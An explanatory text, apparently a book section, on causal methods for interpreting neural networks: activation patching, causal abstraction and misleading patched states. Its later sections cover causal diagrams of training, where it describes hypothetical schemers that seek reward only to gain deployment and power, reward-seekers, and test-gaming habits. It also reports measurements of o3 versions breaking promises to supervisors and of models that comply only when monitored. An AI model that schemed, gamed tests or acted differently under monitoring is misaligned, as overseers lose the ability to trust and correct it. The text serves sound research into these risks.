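In activation patching, the new value usually comes from a second input. Mueller describes a language model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To find out whether a component affects this choice, a researcher takes four steps:

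1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how much higher it scores "are" than "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one.
4. Measure how much the difference in scores has changed.

Researchers call this change the component's indirect effect. They sometimes use other replacements, such as zero or the component's average activation over a sample of ordinary text. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, half the sample has plural subjects, and the model prefers "are" when the activation is above 0.6.

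| Replacement | New value | Question it answers | Verb after "The manager" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the unit contributed nothing? | is |
| Mean | 0.5 | What if the unit had its average value? | is |
| Patched from "The managers" | 1 | What if the unit had its value for a plural subject? | are |

Someone who set the unit only to zero and to its mean would wrongly conclude that it has no effect on the verb. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero an unprincipled choice unless it is the unit's default value. Zero is the default here, which is why setting the unit to zero changes nothing when the subject is singular. The mean has a different problem, because no input gives this unit its mean value of 0.5. Like the question about removing a training example, the question of what would have happened "if this activation had been different" is too vague to have one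 answer.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to know which algorithm a network uses, as well as which components matter. For this they use causal abstraction, which compares two causal models, a detailed one of the network (L) and a simpler one of the algorithm (H). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω that translates interventions. The two models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

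τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Run(L_i) stands for the values of all the network's variables after intervention i. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

Suppose an algorithm adds three digits in two steps, S = x + y and then Output = S + z. Here are two networks, each with two hidden units, a and b, and an output of a + b:

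- Network 1: a = x + y and b = z
- Network 2: a = x and b = y + z

Both networks give the right sum for every input. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, they output 6. We then patch in values from the digits 4, 1 and 2, for which S is 5. In the algorithm, setting S to 5 gives 5 + 3 = 8. In Network 1, patching a also gives 5 + 3 = 8. In Network 2, patching a gives 4 + 5 = 9, patching b gives 1 + 3 = 4, and patching both gives 7. The algorithm matches Network 1 but not Network 2, although the two networks' unpatched outputs are identical.

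Trained networks rarely store a concept in a single unit. One unit might hold x + y + z and another x + y − z, so that x + y is half their sum. Researchers therefore often describe a layer in new coordinates, usually by rotating the old ones, then patch a new coordinate and convert back. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train the rotation, adjusting it until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They score the result by how often the network and the algorithm agree on new patches.

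Geiger and colleagues describe a test with networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Researchers could not find these steps in any set of units, but they found them after rotating the coordinates.

### States that no input would produce

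Even when every patched value comes from a real input, the combination may be one that no input produces. Suppose Network 3 keeps two copies of x + y, called p and q, and outputs their average plus z. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, both copies are 3 and the output is 6. If we patch only p from the digits 4, 1 and 2, the copies are 5 and 3, their average is 4 and the output is 7. No input makes the copies differ. A real input with x + y = 5 and z = 3, such as 4, 1 and 3, gives an output of 8.

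Overwriting p resembles one of Lewis's miracles, because one equation fails while the input and everything else before p stay the same. If we choose a different input instead, every equation holds but something earlier changes, which resembles backtracking. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that shows when this difference matters. A layer's state is natural if some input produces it. Patching always leads to another natural state exactly when the natural states include every combination of the values that the individual coordinates can take.

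Network 1 meets this condition, because any possible value of x + y can occur with any z. Every patch of its hidden layer therefore has the same result as some real input, so it makes no difference whether we use a miracle or backtrack. Most shapes don't meet the condition. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, they include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

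An unnatural state can produce the expected output through a mechanism the network does not normally use. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and outputs A if any of three units is active. Inputs in class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. To change the output for a B input to A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state to that input's state. For one of the two B states, this activates only the third unit, at 0.5, and the network outputs A. Because natural inputs never activate that unit, the experiment does not show how the network normally recognises A, although it appears to.

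The same change can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a signal representing context, a value of 0.9 leads to a third answer, C, from the altered state but never from a natural state. A researcher who tested the change without the signal would miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states for three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three methods produced states outside the natural range. To try to reduce the problem, they trained two mappings on a small artificial task, one to produce the right outputs and the other to produce states close to natural ones with the right values. Along the dimensions that mattered, the Wasserstein distance between natural and patched states was 0.032 for the first mapping and 0.007 for the second, and both gave the right output more than 99 per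 cent of the time. Across 30 mappings, those with a greater distance in training tended to be less accurate on classes left out of training, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating unused parts of a network but does not remove it.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automatically flags a patched activation that is more than 2 standard deviations from the natural ones. It then labels the activation "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and "harmless" otherwise. The flag is useful, but the labels are less reliable, because a large effect may come from the network's normal mechanism and an effect that is small in one context may be large in another.

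### Mappings that can match anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the new coordinates to be a rotation of the old ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible mapping is allowed, any algorithm matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
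- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The theorem covers patches whose values come from other inputs. Each state identifies its input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. After a patch, the mapping can produce a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

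Network 2 doesn't meet the second assumption, since the digits 1, 2, 3 and the digits 1, 3, 2 give it the same hidden state. But suppose b stored y + 10z, which is 32 when y is 2 and z is 3. A mapping could then recover both digits and calculate x + y, even if no later part of the network used that sum.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as mappings, which are more flexible than rotations. For the task with two pairs of objects, these mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. Rotations matched it much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the relevant information was no longer there. The more flexible mappings also reached more than 80 per cent in an untrained network with random weights.

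The researchers then tested the Pythia language models on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink. Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. Flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. The version with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings came close only when the model was fully trained. Untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

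Some attempts failed. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, every kind of mapping scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. This was probably because even the flexible mappings were too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from the mapping's training data.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even agree that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm, because the mapping shows how to control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that a mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do so. The failure on unseen names supports their argument. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings where there is reason to think that the network stores a concept linearly. Otherwise,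 researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Lewis's framework has a similar weakness. For any acyclic causal model, some ordering of worlds reproduces it, so we learn little from finding one until something limits which orderings we may use. The freedom to choose a mapping also makes a claim about a network hard to refute. A researcher who tries another mapping after every failed match reasons much like Sofia in Jørgensen and colleagues' example.

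### A carry that the model doesn't need

Limiting mappings to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. One hypothesis is that it works out whether to carry a one, as children learn to do. If so, patching the carry value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which needs one, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

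Rotations could not produce this result reliably. A slightly more flexible mapping could, by rotating the coordinates and then applying a linear change to two of them. But those two coordinates combined two unrelated directions in the layer. One direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other raised or lowered the answer by 10.

We can reproduce the effect with two units. Let d be 1 if a sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose that nothing later in the network uses d. Let s be a unit that adds 10 × s to the answer and is 0 for both sums. Now define m = d + s and n = d − s. For 27 + 64, m and n are both 1, and for 18 + 11 they are both −1. If we run 27 + 64 but patch in only m from 18 + 11, then m = −1 and n = 1. This means d = 0 and s = −1, so the answer falls by 10. The patch changes s because d differs between the two sums, even though d never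 affects s in the network.

When the researchers removed both directions from the layer, Llama still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent when they removed two random directions. Other components may have made up for part of the loss, but the model doesn't seem to need these directions to add. They used the same method to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule.

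Keeping patched states close to natural ones would not reliably prevent this. The direction that changes the output may be one the network uses for other inputs, so the patched state may itself occur naturally.

### Testing explanations with new inputs

Many questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without intervening on its internal states. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. In one case, someone had asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

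The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing the error. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". "Upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

Changing a prompt is an intervention on an exogenous variable, so it leaves the network's equations intact and can't create an internal state that no input produces. Lewis and Pearl would agree about what would have happened with the new names. It is still difficult to change only one thing at a time. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments in which an edit changed several things at once, or in which any small rewording would have changed the answer.

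They also tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results of such experiments. A second agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

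This result is not evidence against activation patching, because the researchers excluded tools that intervene. The agent could have used such tools to approximate the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. The same kinds of reading tools had also helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide some behaviour.

Prompt edits are also limited, because they can't distinguish Network 1 from Network 2. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to know what the network will output, but it does if she plans to edit the hidden layer, since the same edit can give 8 in one network and 9 in the other.

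### What a similarity ordering could add

Activation patching already relies on a judgement of similarity. Mueller's second input is "The managers" because it differs from "The manager" as little as possible while requiring a different verb. If the researcher used "The dogs in the garden" instead, a component might affect the verb because it represents animals or places. In Network 3, several inputs have x + y = 5 and z = 3. Two of them change only one digit of the original input, either by raising x from 1 to 3 or by raising y from 2 to 4. They are equally close to the original, but the choice between them doesn't matter here because the output is 8 for both.

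An ordering could also help choose the patched state. Suppose we ask what Network 3 would have output if x + y had been 5. We could overwrite one copy of the sum, which changes the fewest units and gives an output of 7, or both copies, which gives a natural state and an output of 8. Lewis's own priorities don't clearly favour the natural state. Overwriting one stored number is a small miracle no matter how unusual the resulting state is, and it leaves more of the past unchanged than a different input would. An ordering that ranks natural states first is closer to the method of Hao and colleagues, who backtrack to avoid values that are too unusual given their causes.

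Which ordering is better depends on what the engineer wants to know. If she is studying how Network 3 normally adds, 8 is the useful answer, because the two copies always agree in normal operation. To get that answer, she has to add a requirement that the equations don't contain, namely that the patched state be one that some input would produce. If she plans to run the network with p fixed at 5, she needs the ordinary interventionist answer, 7, even though no input would produce the resulting state.

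Meeting such a requirement would not be enough to show that Llama carries a one when it adds. The researchers had to look at what each of the two directions did on its own, then check whether the model could add without them.

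## Causal diagrams that predict what training will select

Patching shows something about how a trained network works. A developer may also want to know before training what a run is likely to produce, especially what the system will try to achieve. Two systems with different motives can behave identically in training and very differently in use. Some AI safety researchers try to forecast these motives by drawing a causal diagram of training.

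### From a cognitive pattern to influence in deployment

The behavioral selection model, which dates from December 2025, is a diagram of this kind. It begins with a cognitive pattern, which is any part of a system's processing that helps to determine what it does. Three arrows lead on from there:

1. The pattern affects how the system behaves in training.
2. The behaviour affects how much reward the system gets.
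3. The reward affects how much influence the pattern has in deployment, when people use the finished system, because training strengthens whatever led to high reward.

Suppose a language model tends to sound certain about drug doses. If raters prefer confident answers, training rewards and strengthens this tendency, so the released model sounds certain more often.

To forecast motives, we look for patterns whose behaviour in training would do most to give them influence later. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the most successful patterns into three families by where their goals lie in the diagram. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward. Schemers pursue a consequence of that influence, such as long-term power, and seek reward only so that they will be deployed. Kludges are collections of narrower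 drives, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the known tests. These drives correlate with reward on the training tasks, but the system isn't aiming at reward.

All of these patterns can produce the same behaviour in training, but they produce different behaviour when reward, deployment and power require different actions. In the table, an influence-seeker is a fitness-seeker whose goal is deployment, whether or not deployment brings reward.

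| Pattern | Ordinary training task | High reward now, but no deployment afterwards | A safe chance to gain long-term power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Earns reward | Takes the reward | Takes it if it increases the current reward |
| Influence-seeker | Earns reward | Turns the reward down | May well take it |
| Schemer | Earns reward | Turns the reward down | Takes it |
| Kludge | Earns reward | Depends on its habits | Unlikely to pursue it competently |

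The diagram doesn't determine which of these patterns training will produce, because all of them are equally likely to be selected. Redwood Research therefore adds an argument about simplicity. A schemer has to reason that seeking reward serves another goal. If that step never changes what the system does in training, it may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but it depends on how networks store and lose habits, which the diagram leaves out.

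Readers also objected that the model ignores reflection. In 2026 its author agreed, and said that reflection might be the main influence on an AI's motives. Evolution selected some human motives, but culture explains many others. Similarly, systems that keep memories and exchange messages with other copies of themselves might change their goals after training.

### How fast a pattern spreads

A toy model from 2026 describes selection with equations. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, S the average reward on those attempts, and L the average reward on the rest, which depends on local skill at that particular task. Then

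average reward = pS + (1 − p)L

Suppose training adjusts the log-odds of each of these numbers in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The log-odds of p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Calculus then gives these rates of change:

- for the log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(S − L)
- for the log-odds of L: (1 − p)L(1 − L)

If p starts at 0.01, S at 0.8 and L at 0.4, the first rate is about 0.004 and the second about 0.24, so local skill improves about 60 times as fast. Local skill catches up while reasoning about reward is still rare, and the reasoning then has no advantage.

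Now suppose there are 100 such tasks, and that the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, while local skills don't carry over at all. The first rate is then 100 times as high, at about 0.4, and it increases further as the habit spreads. Reward-seeking takes over before local skills can catch up. This takes more tasks if the habit is rarer at the start. So training on varied tasks might produce a reward-seeker even if training on any one of them would not.

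Commenters pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so generality can't be what distinguishes reward-seeking from ordinary competence. They added that the equations leave out the effort each kind of reasoning takes. Knowing what a grader rewards may be of little use to a system that can't write the program. The toy model's author suggested measuring the rates and the carry-over in small language models before applying the equations to real training runs.

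### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used causal diagrams to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm would set different prices if its customers were less sensitive to price, so it is an agent. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

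To represent this, each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. Because it can slip, it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. One mechanism variable stands for the chance of slipping, one for where the cheese tends to be, and one for the mouse's policy. An arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the policy, because a mouse that had learned with the cheese usually on the left would choose differently.

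If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese had usually been on the left, would the mouse usually have found it?

| | Chance the cheese is on the right | Policy | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | 90% | Go right | 70% |
| Cheese moved, policy frozen | 10% | Go right | 30% |
| Cheese moved before the mouse learned | 10% | Go left | 70% |

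The answer is no if the mouse has already learned its policy and yes if it hasn't. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change made after the policy is learned post-policy and one made before it pre-policy. The same ambiguity arises if an engineer asks whether a language model would still have given its confident advice about drug doses if raters had preferred caution. If the raters had changed their minds after training, the model would have given the same advice and received a lower rating. If they had preferred caution all along, it would probably have learned to be cautious.

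Lewis's analysis can give both answers too. The closest worlds share our whole training run if the raters' preference changes after training, but not if it changes before. An ordinary causal model could also give both answers if it had separate variables for the raters' preference during and after training. Mechanism variables are therefore a shorthand. Changing one stands for changing every trial from which the mouse learns, while changing an ordinary variable affects a single trial after the mouse has learned. The notation is useful because engineers who use it have to specify which kind of change they mean.

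When agents adapt to one another, their mechanism variables can form a loop, and the model may have several solutions, as other models with feedback do. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker deciding whether to go to university and an automated system deciding whether to hire. Their example has three kinds of outcome in which neither could do better by changing its policy alone. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5 depending on the kind of outcome, so a question about the payoff has a set of answers. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to changes that only some of the agents know about.

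### What counts as the system

On this definition, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Similarly, a thermostat would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

The definition also provides a test for goals. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse learns again, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is. It therefore cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the original setup, the mouse adapts to where the cheese tends to be even though nothing further depends on getting the cheese, so getting the cheese is a goal in itself. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments recovers the correct diagram if the agents always choose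 the best available policy and a few other assumptions hold.

The result depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as adaptive depends on a reference point we have to choose. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that any variable counts as an agent if we give it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. They exclude such trivial cases by requiring that the variable's behaviour change in some circumstances. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal.

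A system that adapts well may need a causal model of its own. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider tasks such as classifying images, where the decision doesn't affect what the agent is deciding about. They prove that for almost all such tasks, anyone who knew an agent's best policy under a wide enough range of changes could work out the causal model behind its data by finding the points at which the best decision switches. If the agent's policies are only nearly the best, the recovered model is approximate. The theorem doesn't cover the mouse, because the mouse's decisions affect what it is deciding about.

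### Predictions that depend on the arrows

A sceptic can say that these diagrams only restate counterfactuals. The arrow from reward to influence means that if a pattern had earned less reward, it would have had less influence or been absent, and Lewis's analysis handles that sentence without a diagram. The arrows in *Discovering Agents* are open to the same objection, because its method for finding them is to change one variable, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one changes. After training, one can also say of any surviving pattern that it must have earned enough reward, just as Sofia could always explain away Omar's results. "Cognitive pattern" is at least as vague a variable as honesty, which makes such explanations easier.

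The sceptic is right about what a single arrow means, but the sentence about reward does not reliably predict what training will select. In the toy model with one task, reasoning about reward initially gets twice as much reward as local skill, yet it stays rare.

A diagram also makes predictions through the arrows it leaves out. In the three-arrow version of the behavioral selection model, a pattern affects its own influence only through behaviour, so two patterns that always behave alike in training should gain influence equally. But the toy model implies that if one general habit and 100 separate habits produce the same behaviour on 100 tasks, the general habit initially grows 100 times as fast. The three-arrow version's prediction is therefore testable and probably false.

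Redwood Research gives a more precise example. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones often counting for less. Suppose a system takes two actions and gets a reward of 1 after the first and 0 after the second. The total reward is 1, but the second action's return is 0. Raising the first reward to 5 would not strengthen the second action any further. "If it had earned more reward" is therefore ambiguous, and the diagram removes the ambiguity by placing return between reward and selection. Many real training methods also limit how much an action's probability can change in one step, usually to about 20 per cent, and beyond that limit a higher return makes no difference.

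Kenton and colleagues discuss a case where the arrows matter for safety. A recommendation system may push people towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. An earlier diagram implied that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations affects the predicted clicks, and through them the policy. A diagram that includes this influence disagrees with the earlier one about whether the system would recommend different things if people's opinions became easier to shift and the developers then refitted the user model and retrained the system. Kenton and colleagues reach their answer by analysing the set-up, not by training such a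 system.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Besides freezing the policy or retraining it under a new reward, researchers can change what a language model believes about the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

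They did this with versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, an older model, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more willing to act on anything in the documents.

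The behavioral selection model would predict this if reward-seeking helped o3 earn reward. But the result does not directly test the arrow from reward to influence, because the researchers did not repeat the run with a different reward, and o3 also became more capable during training. A comparison using the open model gpt-oss-120b is closer to a direct test. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. *Training Natural Schemers (2026)* also reports that reinforcement learning strengthened a planted tendency to comply only when monitored, although the reward did not favour scheming.

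None of these results shows whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two, since both kinds of system adapt to what they believe the grader rewards. The diagram does imply a difference, and Redwood Research proposes to look for it with "honest tests". Developers would truthfully offer a system control of its own reward in an isolated environment, though accepting might prevent its deployment. A reward-seeker should accept, while an influence-seeker or a schemer should behave well and wait. But the system may not believe the offer, and if developers train it on its failures, it may learn to distrust such offers instead of losing the motive.
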